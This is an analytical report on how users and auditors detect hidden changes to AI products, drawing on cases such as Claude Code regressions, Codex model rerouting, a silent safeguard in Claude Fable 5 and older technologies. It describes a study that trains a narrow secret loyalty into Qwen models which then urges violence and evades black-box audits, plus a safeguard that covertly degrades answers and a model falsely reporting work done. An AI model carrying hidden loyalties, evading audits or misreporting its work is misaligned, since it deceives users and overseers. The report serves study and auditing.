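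Anthropic could not reproduce the bug at first, partly because a test without a long pause can't trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made this harder. One, which applied only to staff, concerned how messages queued on the company's servers. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. Some staff were also using a different version, meant for trying out new features.

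The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, and then several kinds of automated test. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the code to review, along with the related code it needed for context, the model found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic already knew about the bug when it ran this test, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise in daily use.

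Anthropic had announced the change to reasoning effort through a message in the product. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits at the medium setting. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company then made the setting more prominent, but most people stayed on medium. People can evidently notice worse answers without connecting them to an announcement they have seen, or make the connection and still not act on it.

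Anthropic credited the users who sent reports through the tool's feedback command, or who posted specific examples that others could reproduce, with making the fixes possible. An engineer can replay a recorded session in which Claude forgets why it edited a file, while a message saying that Claude has become stupid only adds to the count of complaints.

Some people had also complained that they were using up their allowance unusually fast. This looked like a separate problem at first, but Anthropic believes the reasoning bug caused it. Anthropic's servers store conversation text they have already processed to avoid processing it again, but the bug kept changing that text, so the servers had to reprocess it. The faster usage was in some ways better evidence than the forgetfulness, because people could compare the number on their usage meter with the previous week's.

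Users who keep detailed records can learn more about a change. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, mentions a widely shared analysis attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD. Laurenzo posted it on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and report faults. It covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions with more than 234,000 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a program) and compared performance with Laurenzo's earlier results. The pharmacist would have needed a similar store of old answers to detect a modest decline. Such records can show when a decline happened, but unless the tasks have stayed much the same, they can't show whether the model changed or the work people gave it did.

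Anthropic published its postmortem on 23 April, seven weeks after the first of the three changes. By then some users felt the company had gaslit them, according to InfoQ. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open and said it had documented the causes in full.

### Evidence in users' own logs

Some changes leave evidence that software can record, such as the name of the model that answered or the number of tokens it used. Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, can save these details on the user's computer.

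On 12 February 2026, a Codex user with an expensive subscription noticed that the tool had become much slower since the morning and felt very different. The user switched on detailed logging and found that the answers were coming from GPT-5.2 instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the user's post on the technology forum Hacker News, includes the line from the log and a link to a report on Codex's GitHub page. The user had turned a vague suspicion into a checkable claim in less than a day, without having to judge the quality of any answers. The user later wrote that the problem had come back and was now easy to recognise.

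The log identified the model but not the reason for the switch. A week earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex with additional cybersecurity safeguards, described in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a post on OpenAI's forum, another customer claimed that the company now required proof of identity to use the model. A safety rule could therefore have caused the switch. But the user with the log was already verified when the problem came back, so a missing identity check would not explain the recurrence. A fault or a shortage of computing capacity would also fit the log.

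A second discovery came from counting reasoning tokens. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Codex records how many tokens those steps take. In June 2026, vguptaa45 reported on GitHub, in *GPT-5.5 Codex reasoning-token clustering*, that GPT-5.5 used exactly 516 reasoning tokens suspiciously often, with smaller clusters around 1,034 and 1,552. These numbers are about 518 apart. Ordinary differences in task difficulty would not produce such a pattern, so some mechanism probably lies behind it, but the counts alone can't show which.

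*GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026), a blog post about the discovery, reports that the GitHub user examined 390,195 responses from 865 sessions and that 3,363 of the responses used exactly 516 reasoning tokens. The reported rate was 44.0% for GPT-5.5, 19.8% for GPT-5.4 and 0.34% for GPT-5.2.

These percentages can't be shares of all the responses. The reported rate for all models other than GPT-5.5 combined was 1.3%, and 1.3% of 390,195 is more than 5,000, well above the total of 3,363. They are probably shares of a smaller group, such as responses with fairly long reasoning. The difference between models would still be meaningful if vguptaa45 chose that group in the same way for each model.

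The rise in the monthly rate from 4.25% in April to 53.30% in May also doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI changed the service. The monthly figures seem to cover all models together, so the rate could have jumped because this user moved from older models to GPT-5.5 in May.

Another user, nsingh2, ran one hard problem ten times. Four runs stopped at exactly 516 reasoning tokens and gave wrong answers, while the other six used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and were all correct. If reasoning length were unrelated to accuracy, the four wrong answers would all fall on the four short runs only once in 210 times. But this was a small test on a single problem, and it doesn't show why the short runs stopped. The software around the model may have cut them off, or the model may have ended its reasoning early, as it would on an easy problem.

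Some users suspected that OpenAI was allocating reasoning in fixed blocks of about 512 tokens. Others said that adding "THIS IS HARD" to a prompt brought back longer reasoning, which would fit either explanation. Vguptaa45 did not claim to have proved that anything was cutting the reasoning short. OpenAI had not given a cause by 9 July.

*GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a post on OpenAI's forum, is an example of a complaint without such data. The poster wrote that the model no longer followed instructions and declared work finished when it wasn't, but admitted to having no solid evidence. The poster may have met the same problem, a different one or none. By contrast, other users could check their own files for the number 516.

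A log that records the model's name would show a switch to GPT-5.2, but not a line added to the system prompt of GPT-5.3-Codex. The name also comes from the provider's servers, so users have to trust that it is correct.

### Why some changes came to light sooner

The share of users affected was a poor guide to how soon anyone could explain a change. Claude Code's lower default reached everyone who had not picked their own setting, and Anthropic took about five weeks to reverse it. The Codex user confirmed the switch to GPT-5.2 in an afternoon, without knowing whether it had affected anyone else. A larger share produces more complaints, as Anthropic found on 29 August 2025, but someone still has to find the cause, because complaints about quality mostly show only that people are unhappy.

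People can notice a change that reaches few users if it produces a very odd answer. One irrelevant reply about South Africa would have been enough to raise questions, even for a reader who did not know how Grok usually answers. Ordinary-looking answers are much harder to judge, and for these a trace of what the system did helped most. The searches that Grok 4 displayed and the model name in the Codex log revealed behaviour that few people would have recognised from the answers alone. Users who keep logs can also search them months later for a pattern that somebody else has just discovered.

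For an auditor, this means that p depends partly on the product. A programming tool that records every session on the user's computer gives its users a far better chance of noticing a change than a phone app that shows only the finished answer. p also depends on the users' occupations. Programmers know how to read a log and where to report a fault, which may be why three of these cases involve programming tools. The staff of the pharmacist's hospital would probably do worse with the same evidence.

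### The changes that nobody found

The changes described so far are all ones that somebody noticed, and the changes that nobody noticed are likely to be different. Suppose there were 100 hidden changes to AI products, 20 of them glaring and 80 subtle, and users noticed 90% of the glaring ones but only 5% of the subtle ones. The public record would contain 18 glaring changes and four subtle ones. Someone who studied it would conclude that about four in five hidden changes are glaring, when the true figure is one in five. The record would also not show that users had missed the other 78 changes.

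Discovery times are biased in the same way. A change has a discovery time only if somebody discovers it, so an average over known cases leaves out the longest delays.

None of the known changes targeted a single account or tenant, but this is only weak evidence that such changes are rare. Even if 100 hospitals like the pharmacist's each had their own hidden change, there would be an 82% chance of no reports in a given month, based on the earlier estimate of 0.002 reports a month for one hospital.

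The record also depends on what companies choose to publish. Without Anthropic's postmortem, people would know that many users complained in August 2025, but not that a routing error was partly to blame. xAI's two unauthorised edits were clumsy enough for users to spot, so they are a poor guide to how often users would catch a more careful insider. The times below, counted from the start of each change where the start is known, are therefore likely to be shorter than those for hidden changes in general.

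| Case | Scope | How odd the answers looked | Time to public notice | Time to explanation | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Anyone who tagged Grok on X | Very odd | Hours | Less than two days | Irrelevant politics in public replies |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Some contested questions, whoever asked | Ordinary | About a day | Less than a week | Displayed searches for Musk's posts |
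| Claude, August to September 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, plus two other faults | Mostly just worse, some with stray characters | Scattered complaints within days, a clear jump after three weeks | Six weeks | Persistent complaints and detailed user reports |
| Claude Code, March to April 2026 | Different users for each of three changes | Less capable, forgetful or repetitive | Soon after the first change | Seven weeks | Examples that engineers could reproduce |
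| Codex rerouting, February 2026 | Unknown | Slower and different | Less than a day for one user | No reason in the log | Name of the model in the log |
| Codex reasoning length, June 2026 | Unknown, measured mainly in one user's logs | Wrong answers to some hard problems | Unknown, since the start date is unclear | None by 9 July | Repeated counts of exactly 516 tokens |

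## Changes confined to a topic, account, region or business customer

When a change to a model applies only under some condition, that condition determines who gets altered answers and who can check a suspected change. Two changes that reach the same number of users can differ greatly in who can check them, depending on whether the condition is a topic, a region, an account or a business customer.

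### Who is left to check

Anyone who asks about the topic can get an altered answer when a change is limited by topic alone. If a chatbot's answers about storing insulin changed, a pharmacist in Portugal, a journalist in Berlin and an auditor with a new account could all get an altered answer. Once someone publicly raises a suspicion, thousands of people can test it the same day, as they could with Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts. It is harder for someone to become suspicious in the first place, because only people who ask about the topic see altered answers. As with a global change, comparing answers with one another won't help them notice it. The pharmacist can check the leaflet in the insulin box, but many topics have no such reference.

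If a change is limited to one region, people abroad don't see the altered answers, so their answers are useful for comparison. Travellers, relatives across a border and local testers can ask the same question inside and outside the region. But they need to know how the company decides which country a user is in, which might be by network address, billing details or the country where the user opened the account. A Portuguese visitor to Madrid changes only the network address, so getting the same short answers in both countries wouldn't rule out a change limited to Portugal. The testers also need to ask in the same language, because answers can differ between languages even without a targeted change.

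When a change is limited to one account, only the account's owner sees it. The owner could compare answers with almost any other account, but would first have to suspect a change and then convince other people. Anyone who asks the same question from their own account gets an ordinary answer and may reasonably attribute the difference to personalisation or sampling variation. An auditor who picked accounts at random would almost never pick the affected one.

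A business customer has more people who could notice a change than a single account does, but they may be less free to talk about it. A hospital, for example, may forbid its staff to paste answers about patients into a public forum or another chatbot. An outside auditor can't log in without the hospital's permission. The hospital may also have added its own instructions and documents to the chatbot, which would make its answers differ from the public product's even without tampering. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that secrecy about prompts has already limited testing elsewhere: some organisations that evaluate AI models withheld their private test questions from Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

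A change can also combine these limits. Suppose the hospital's 200 staff send 1,000 questions a week, and a change affects only the 1% that concern one drug. It would alter 40 answers in four weeks. If those answers were spread randomly among the staff, about 36 people would see at least one, but only three or four would see two or more. Hardly anyone would see enough of them to notice a pattern, even if all the staff were experts.

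| Limit | Who can get an altered answer | Useful baseline | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Anyone who asks about it | Old answers, rival products, reference works | Other users' answers on the topic match |
| Region | Residents, and testers who meet the condition | The same question from another country | Working out how the company determines the country |
| Account | The owner | Almost any other account | Nobody else can reproduce the answer |
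| Low-volume tenant | Its staff | An account outside the tenant, with the same instructions | Few altered answers, and rules against sharing them |

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a hidden change limited to one topic. The launch post said that classifiers would hand requests in three areas to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. Those areas were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the post left out a fourth area, which appeared only in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card.

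The fourth area was help with developing frontier language models, the most advanced kind. Anthropic's examples included building the systems that train such models and designing the chips they run on. For these requests, the serving layer would make Fable 5's help less effective by changing the prompt or the running model, without telling the user. Fable 5 would not refuse or switch to another model. Anthropic estimated that these changes would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

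These percentages don't show what share of an affected organisation's requests received altered answers. If all the altered answers went to 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average number of requests, the share would be 30%. If they instead sent 30 times the average, it would be 1%.

The change depended on topic, but it would have worked partly like one limited to particular business customers, because few organisations build frontier models. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company wrote that the safeguard would avoid helping those most willing to break that rule. Such people are unlikely to complain publicly about poor help with banned work.

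The people who raised the alarm had read Anthropic's system card. A Hacker News discussion of the card opened on launch day, and within an hour a commenter had quoted the passage. The next day, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) described a backlash that began within hours and included open-model researchers, a former White House adviser, former Anthropic staff and safety experts who usually side with the company.

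Anthropic announced the reversal within about 48 hours of the release. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), published on 11 June, quoted the company's apology and its statement that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The reversal ended the secrecy but kept the restriction, as Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* noted.

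Anthropic also rewrote section 1.5 and recorded the change in the card's changelog. The new version lists frontier development with the other areas, with the same visible model switch in the apps and the same block in the API. The explanation of the risk and the three examples of restricted work are almost unchanged.

Two smaller differences matter to an auditor. Anthropic first wrote that the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding work, and later that it should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. It also removed the estimates of 0.03% and 0.1%, which described a safeguard that no longer existed. It gave no new ones, so outsiders could not tell how much wider the visible version's reach was. Someone who opened the card in July would not have found the original estimates. They remain in posts by people who copied the passage, which is a good reason for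 auditors to save dated copies of any published policy they use as a baseline.

### Could anyone have noticed from the answers?

Nobody in the public discussion during those days showed that they had identified the safeguard from Fable 5's answers alone. AINews (2026), a digest of online discussion, summarised two Reddit complaints that came close. One user said that Fable 5 had sabotaged the settings of a language model on the user's own computer, for example by cutting the amount of text it could consider to 256 tokens. Another said that Fable 5 had invented results when asked to analyse a model's internal workings. Both comments appeared under a post about the hidden safeguard, so the users already had an explanation available. Neither reported comparing the answers with unaltered ones, and it isn't clear that either task counted as frontier development. Ordinary mistakes by the model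 would explain both complaints.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was checking some doubtful mathematics in a machine-learning paper when the software switched to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had by then made the safeguard visible. The commenter said the work was still good and that they would not have known about the switch without the notice. This is limited evidence about whether users notice weaker answers, because it is one person's experience of a substitute model, and a steered Fable 5 might have behaved differently.

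Anthropic's development work suggests that changes to a running model can show in its behavior. According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which led to apparent distress in the model. The company therefore tracked signs of distress as it developed the safeguard, and found that the version it launched did not increase them. Users might have spotted the prototypes more easily than the launched version, but Anthropic did not publish a test of whether people could tell the difference.

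The lack of a discovery is very weak evidence about whether users would have noticed the safeguard, because they had so little time. Suppose it affected 3,000 AI engineers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing and reporting it within a month, which is 100 times the rate assumed earlier for ordinary users. The chance of at least one report would be 95% in a month but only 18% in two days. Users had even less time to discover the safeguard unprompted, since people were discussing the passage on launch day. The model was also new, so nobody had old answers from Fable 5 for comparison. Then, on 12 June, Anthropic suspended all access to the model after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

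General tests of ability would probably have missed the safeguard as well. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so the difference between their scores shows roughly how much the safeguards affect performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming and command-line tasks, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials but still scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. Anthropic ran 445 trials of Mythos 5. If it ran as many of Fable 5, and the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine.

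A tester who saw only those two scores could therefore have mistaken a change in a fifth of the trials for noise. Opus 4.8 is a strong model, and a worse substitute would have left a bigger gap. But a change to 0.03% of requests would not visibly change a general score, however bad the altered answers were. To detect it, a tester would need to ask questions about the affected topic, which requires some idea of what that topic is.

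### Arguments for and against silence

Anthropic defended hiding the safeguard by arguing that people can probe a visible one. Jailbreaking tools, which are designed to get around safeguards, often send many versions of a request and build on those that come closest to working. The UK AI Security Institute has published a method that did this successfully against Anthropic's classifiers. Such a tool can detect a block notice immediately, but a slightly worse answer is much less useful to it because someone has to judge the quality of each attempt.

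To stay effective, a visible safeguard has to cover a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. thezvi argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had chosen silence to keep the number of affected users small. When the company reversed the policy, it warned that with visible safeguards its classifiers would flag more harmless requests by mistake. By this argument, silence had spared some users an interruption.

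Users can't report the error when a hidden safeguard flags their request by mistake. They were already sharing examples of the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the filters as quite sensitive based on these examples. Anthropic can use such complaints to correct its classifiers. After the reversal, it asked people to report mistakes with a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form. Someone who had only received a poor answer about training a model would have had no reason to use them. Anthropic could also have widened a hidden safeguard over time, and users would have noticed only a vague decline in quality.

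Silent safeguards also affect people whose answers have not changed. thezvi argued that if a safeguard touches only 0.03% of queries but people worry about 3%, the result is far worse than openly downgrading 0.3%. The 3% was a guess, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports this worry from conversations with many friends in safety research. Almost none of them could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, which made them very reluctant to use Fable 5.

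It is also unclear how long silently weakening answers would have stopped a determined evader. One commenter on the same post predicted that China would need only a few hours to recognise the weakened answers and would then treat them as refusals. Another replied that this would be hard for someone who had never seen the full model's work on the same tasks. That is convincing for a new model, but less so once evaders have had months to compare answers. The post's author also asked why, if silent weakening is so much more robust, Anthropic did not use it for biological and cyber risks, which seem more serious. Anthropic's explanation only partly answers this question. It said that it wanted to release the model quickly and that robust visible safeguards take time to build.

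A company could hide a safeguard from users and still disclose it to an independent auditor. Anthropic, for instance, could have let an auditor read a sample of the flagged requests and find false positives without telling evaders which requests had triggered the safeguard.

### When auditors don't know the condition

Anthropic had told auditors what to look for in Fable 5, but an experiment on secret loyalties shows how much harder the task is without that help. A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency, deliberately given to a model, to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal. Researchers describe these loyalties partly by their activation breadth, the range of situations that trigger them. This can vary from acting only when a certain password appears to looking for a chance to help the principal in every conversation.

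Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to favour one politician in a narrow set of conversations. If a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to commit violence or sabotage. Otherwise it was meant to behave like a normal assistant.

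The loyalty appeared in about 70% of matching conversations at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the condition, and at most 1% of those about a different politician. An ordinary user would almost never have come across it.

The researchers then audited the models as an outsider would, looking only at the models' outputs. One set of audits was static, meaning it used fixed prompts. They tried five techniques, such as asking the model directly about hidden loyalties or writing the beginning of a confession for the model to continue. They gave each technique 30 attempts per model and repeated the audits with different amounts of inside knowledge.

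The loyalty depended on both the user's views and the politician. When the auditors did not know the politician's name, they found the loyalty in 0% of attempts, even when they knew what kind of conversation would activate it. Once they knew the name, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models, and the other techniques revealed it in 0% to 13%.

The samples were small, so no successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. Combining the five techniques gives 150 attempts for each model and level of knowledge, which lowers the upper limit to about 2%. More attempts might have produced an occasional success, but an auditor would still need a way to recognise it.

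The researchers also tested the models in longer conversations using Petri, an automated auditor that adapts as it talks to a model, but this did little better. Its scores did not reliably separate loyal models from untrained ones until the researchers gave it both the politician and the activating condition. It then triggered the behaviour in 40% to 50% of 20 conversations with each main model. But the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, compared with 40% for its trained counterpart. An audit of this kind therefore needs an unaltered model for comparison, because an auditor who had tested only the trained model would have taken its loyal-looking answers as proof of tampering.

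An auditor who knows neither the condition nor the principal can try every combination, but with 50 plausible conditions, 100 possible principals and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the most likely principals and conditions. For the hospital, an auditor might start with the makers of competing drugs and the questions on which they would most like to influence a pharmacist.

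The experiment used small, old models and one extreme behaviour, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to a commercial chatbot. Lamerton and Roger also trained the loyalty into the models' weights, whereas a serving-layer change doesn't alter the weights. They found that another AI system could pick out suspicious examples in the training data, which is a promising defence. A change made only in the serving layer has no training examples to search, although the rule must exist somewhere in the company's software or settings.

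An auditor must meet the condition to detect either kind of change. If a general audit found nothing, that would mean only that the auditor had not met the condition, or had met it too rarely to notice the change. Asking a chatbot whether it has been altered would be even less useful for a serving-layer change, because the model may have no information about the software around it.

A serving-layer change is in one respect harder to test for than a trained loyalty, because it can also depend on the account, the contract and the country, which the model may never see. A model with a trained loyalty can react only to its input, so an auditor with a copy of the model could in principle recreate any conversation that triggers the loyalty. But if a serving-layer change is limited to the hospital, an auditor could send the pharmacist's exact question about insulin a thousand times from an outside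 account and get only ordinary answers. To find the change, someone has to ask through the hospital's own account.

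## How hidden targeting came to light in other technologies

Nobody has publicly caught a chatbot provider secretly singling out one account or business customer. In older cases from other industries, products behaved differently under a condition their users didn't know about, and regulators, courts and researchers have since worked out most of the details. Five such cases, which became public between 2015 and 2023, help show who notices a hidden condition and how long it takes.

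### Slow phones and slow links

On 23 January 2017 Apple released an update that slowed some iPhones, according to One Essex Court's *Competition class action against Apple partially struck out* (2026). Apple didn't explain the slowdown until December, in a statement that Gray (2017) quotes in *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone. Here’s Why*. Batteries that are old, cold or nearly empty can't always supply enough power when demand is high, so some phones had been shutting down without warning. The update prevented this by limiting the processor's speed, so two phones of the same model with the same software could run at different speeds, depending on their batteries.

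In September 2017, people who used Geekbench, an app that measures a device's speed, complained about slow iPhones. The app's maker found no obvious cause and could not reproduce the problem, as its founder told Canada's parliament (Poole, 2018, *iPhone Performances and their Batteries*). In December, a Reddit user called TeckFire provided the missing clue. TeckFire had noticed that phones in the iPhone 6 series ran at very different speeds, and that an iPhone 6S sped up again once it had a new battery (WHYY, *Apple says it slows older iPhones to save their battery life*).

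Poole then plotted about 120,000 scores that users had uploaded from the iPhone 6s and iPhone 7. Under version 10.2.0 of Apple's software, the scores formed one large peak. Under version 10.2.1, four smaller peaks appeared at lower scores. An average would have hidden much of this. If one phone in ten ran at 60% of normal speed, the average would fall by only 4%, but a plot would show a separate cluster of slow phones. MacRumors' *Geekbench Results Visualize Possible Link Between iPhone Slowdowns and Degraded Batteries* (2017) covered the plots on 18 December, and Apple confirmed the slowdown two days later.

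Poole also compared 192 Canadian results with 1,580 American ones and found similar patterns in both countries. The comparison was easy because Geekbench had recorded the phone's model, software version and location with each score, whereas complaints about a chatbot rarely include that much detail.

Apple released the update openly, but California alleged that the company had described it as an improvement in power management. In a $113 million settlement with 34 states, Apple agreed to tell users clearly when an update materially affects performance, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (2020). The number of phones that slowed down is still unclear. Tech.co's *Apple iPhone Battery Lawsuit Set for $2 Billion Court Showdown* mentions a British claim on behalf of up to 25 million owners, but that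 figure counts potential claimants.

Users of the social network X found a hidden delay much faster. In August 2023, anyone who clicked a link from X to the New York Times, Reuters, Facebook or several other sites had to wait about five seconds. Elon Musk, who owns X, had publicly attacked or ridiculed every affected company. A user noticed the delay on 4 August and reported it on Hacker News early on 15 August. Reporters confirmed it with their own tests the same day. X began removing it within hours of the first article, The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s X* (2023). Reuters measured a similar delay, and X confirmed the removal without explaining it, according to BusinessLIVE's *Musk’s X throttles links to news sites and social media rivals* (2023).

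The delay depended on where the link led rather than on who clicked it. Links to most other sites opened in a second or less, so any user could compare slow and fast links on the same page without needing an old record or a second account.

X only partly reversed the delay after it became public. A month later, The Markup's *Twitter is still throttling competitors links* (2023) reported a more careful test. Its journalists requested links every hour for four days from computers in New York, Detroit and Los Angeles. Links to Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Substack took an average of 2,544 milliseconds to redirect, compared with 39 milliseconds for links to 59 other sites. Links to the same four sites took less than 50 milliseconds through Bitly, another link-shortening service, so the sites themselves were not slow. The remaining delay was shorter and easier to overlook than the original,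 and it took a planned test to detect it.

### Treating inspectors differently

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars switched the pollution controls fully on only during official emissions tests. This went undiscovered for years, even though the cars spent far more time in normal driving than in tests. The software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 vehicles in the United States were affected, from model years 2009 to 2016.

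Drivers had no practical way to measure these gases, and official laboratories measured them under the very conditions that switched the controls on. The large number of people exposed did not help, because almost none of them could have noticed. A West Virginia University road test exposed the software. For the test, Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

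The university's research centre received only about $69,000 for the work. In a later presentation, CAFEE (2019) said "serendipity played a major role". The case took another 16 months to become public. Federal and Californian regulators investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained the software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. That first notice covered only four-cylinder cars. In November the company told the EPA that all its American 3-litre diesel models since 2009 also had a defeat device.

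Uber did the opposite of Volkswagen and gave inspectors worse service than everyone else. When it started operating without permits in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014, city officers tried to book rides to catch its drivers. Uber tagged 17 accounts with a tool called Greyball, 16 of which belonged to government officials. Over two weeks, it denied those accounts 29 rides. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) shows that only three of the tagged people had requested rides in that time.

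One of the city's officers had recorded a symptom of Greyball on the first day, after booking four Uber rides in half an hour outside a concert hall and having the driver cancel every time. The city included this in a court filing. But drivers cancel for many reasons, and the filing did not compare the officer's bookings with those of an ordinary customer at the same kerb. Greyball became public 27 months later, in March 2017, when the New York Times described it using information from current and former Uber employees.

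The city then looked for signs that Uber or its competitor Lyft had used similar tools since April 2015. At the airport, inspectors could walk up to waiting cars, so the companies could not identify them in advance. Elsewhere, inspectors booked through the app. If a company had sent its best drivers to known inspectors, the drivers booked through the app should have done better than those inspected at the airport. The two groups failed inspections at similar rates and for similar reasons, and did not differ markedly in age or experience. The bureau found no evidence of evasion, but warned that this did not prove there had been none.

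Portland also surveyed 60 other agencies, and 17 replied. Seven had suspected this kind of evasion, and four said they had evidence of it. One had noticed that drivers seemed to take twice as long to arrive when an undercover inspector booked. Only eight of the 17 carried out street inspections, so many of the others would have had little chance to notice. Even after the exposure, a prosecutor ruled that Portland could withhold the complete records as trade secrets, according to Willamette Week's *District Attorney Rod Underhill Rules Uber’s Greyball Technology and Playbook Are a Trade Secret* (2017).

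### A few hundred chosen computers

From June to November 2018, attackers used the update system of the computer maker ASUS to distribute malicious code. The code checked each computer's MAC addresses, which identify its network adapters, against a built-in list. If it found a match, it downloaded a second program. On all other computers, it did nothing the owner was likely to notice.

The security company Kaspersky discovered the attack in January 2019 and published its first findings in March. Over 57,000 of its customers had installed the altered updater. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) estimated that the code might have reached over a million people, and Symantec's *ASUS Software Updates Used for Supply Chain Attacks* estimated up to half a million computers. Kaspersky recovered more than 600 target addresses. If each address belonged to one computer, the attackers targeted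 roughly one in every 800 to 1,700 of the computers they reached.

The altered files came from ASUS's servers and carried valid ASUS signatures, which normally show that a file is genuine. Those checks can't reveal misuse of the company's own systems, and similar checks wouldn't reveal misuse by an insider at an AI company.

Two users reported odd ASUS updates months before the malicious code was discovered, though Kaspersky (2019) could not confirm that either had received it. The first report, in a June 2018 Reddit discussion, described a "critical" update with no name or version number. People in the discussion uploaded a file to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, but it was not one of the altered updates and was apparently the ASUS updater itself. In September another user reported a similar update, and an ASUS account suggested a virus scan.

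### Did narrower changes stay hidden for longer?

The table compares the five cases. The times run from the earliest known date to the first public explanation or confirmation, so they include any investigation that took place in private.

| Case | Condition | Known reach | Time hidden from the public | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Worn, cold or nearly empty battery | Unknown number of phones in several models | 11 months | A Reddit user and the founder of a speed-testing company |
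| X | Link to certain sites | Anyone who clicked one | At least 11 days | A Hacker News user and reporters |
| Volkswagen | No official test under way | About 590,000 US vehicles | About seven years | University researchers and regulators |
| Greyball in Portland | Tagged account | 17 accounts | 27 months | Uber employees and the New York Times |
| ASUS | Network adapter on a list | More than 600 target addresses | Nine months | A security company |

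The five cases form ten pairs. If Apple slowed more phones than Volkswagen sold affected cars, and even more people clicked on slow links on X, then the narrower change stayed hidden longer in seven of the ten pairs. If scope and time hidden were unrelated, at least seven pairs would fit this pattern about 24% of the time, so the result is weak evidence at best. The cases were also selected because they are well documented, which leaves out every change that nobody found. They can therefore illustrate a pattern but can't establish a rate.

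Volkswagen is the clearest exception. Its software affected hundreds of thousands of cars on almost every journey, but drivers couldn't measure the result. Similarly, if users can't check a chatbot's answers, a global change to them might go unnoticed for longer than a narrow change that visibly slows the chatbot.

The cases differ more clearly in who exposed them. Ordinary users helped to expose the changes at Apple and X, which were widespread and easy to notice. Of the two narrowest changes, one came to light through Uber employees and the other through a security company. Outsiders had noticed possible symptoms in both cases but lacked the comparison or the file they needed to explain them.

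Even those discoveries depended on the operations extending beyond a small group of targets. Uber used Greyball in many cities and several countries, so the employees who revealed it were describing a worldwide programme, not just 17 accounts in Portland. The ASUS attackers sent their code to hundreds of thousands of computers to reach a few hundred, and each copy contained a list of targets that Kaspersky could extract. A rule added to a provider's servers by a single employee, and applied only to the pharmacist's hospital, might not be discovered in either way. Nine months and 27 months are therefore not safe upper limits for how long such a rule could last.

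### How far the comparison applies to chatbots

Timings and emissions can be measured precisely. On X, a slowed link took about 65 times as long as a normal one, so a few clicks were enough to show the difference. A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so a small shift in its advice may show up only across many answers. Chatbots are more like these other technologies in features that software can count, such as response times, refusals or the number of reasoning tokens.

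Investigators in three of the cases could also examine something the user owned. The university could put its own instruments in a Volkswagen, Poole could compare scores from before and after an iPhone update, and Kaspersky found the original ASUS file that the attackers had altered. People who use a chatbot have no copy of the serving layer, and once a provider changes it, they usually can't go back to the old version. X and Uber are more like chatbots in this respect, because the hidden rules ran on the companies' own systems. Outsiders could time X's links from any account, but they needed a tagged account or help from someone inside Uber to see what Greyball did.

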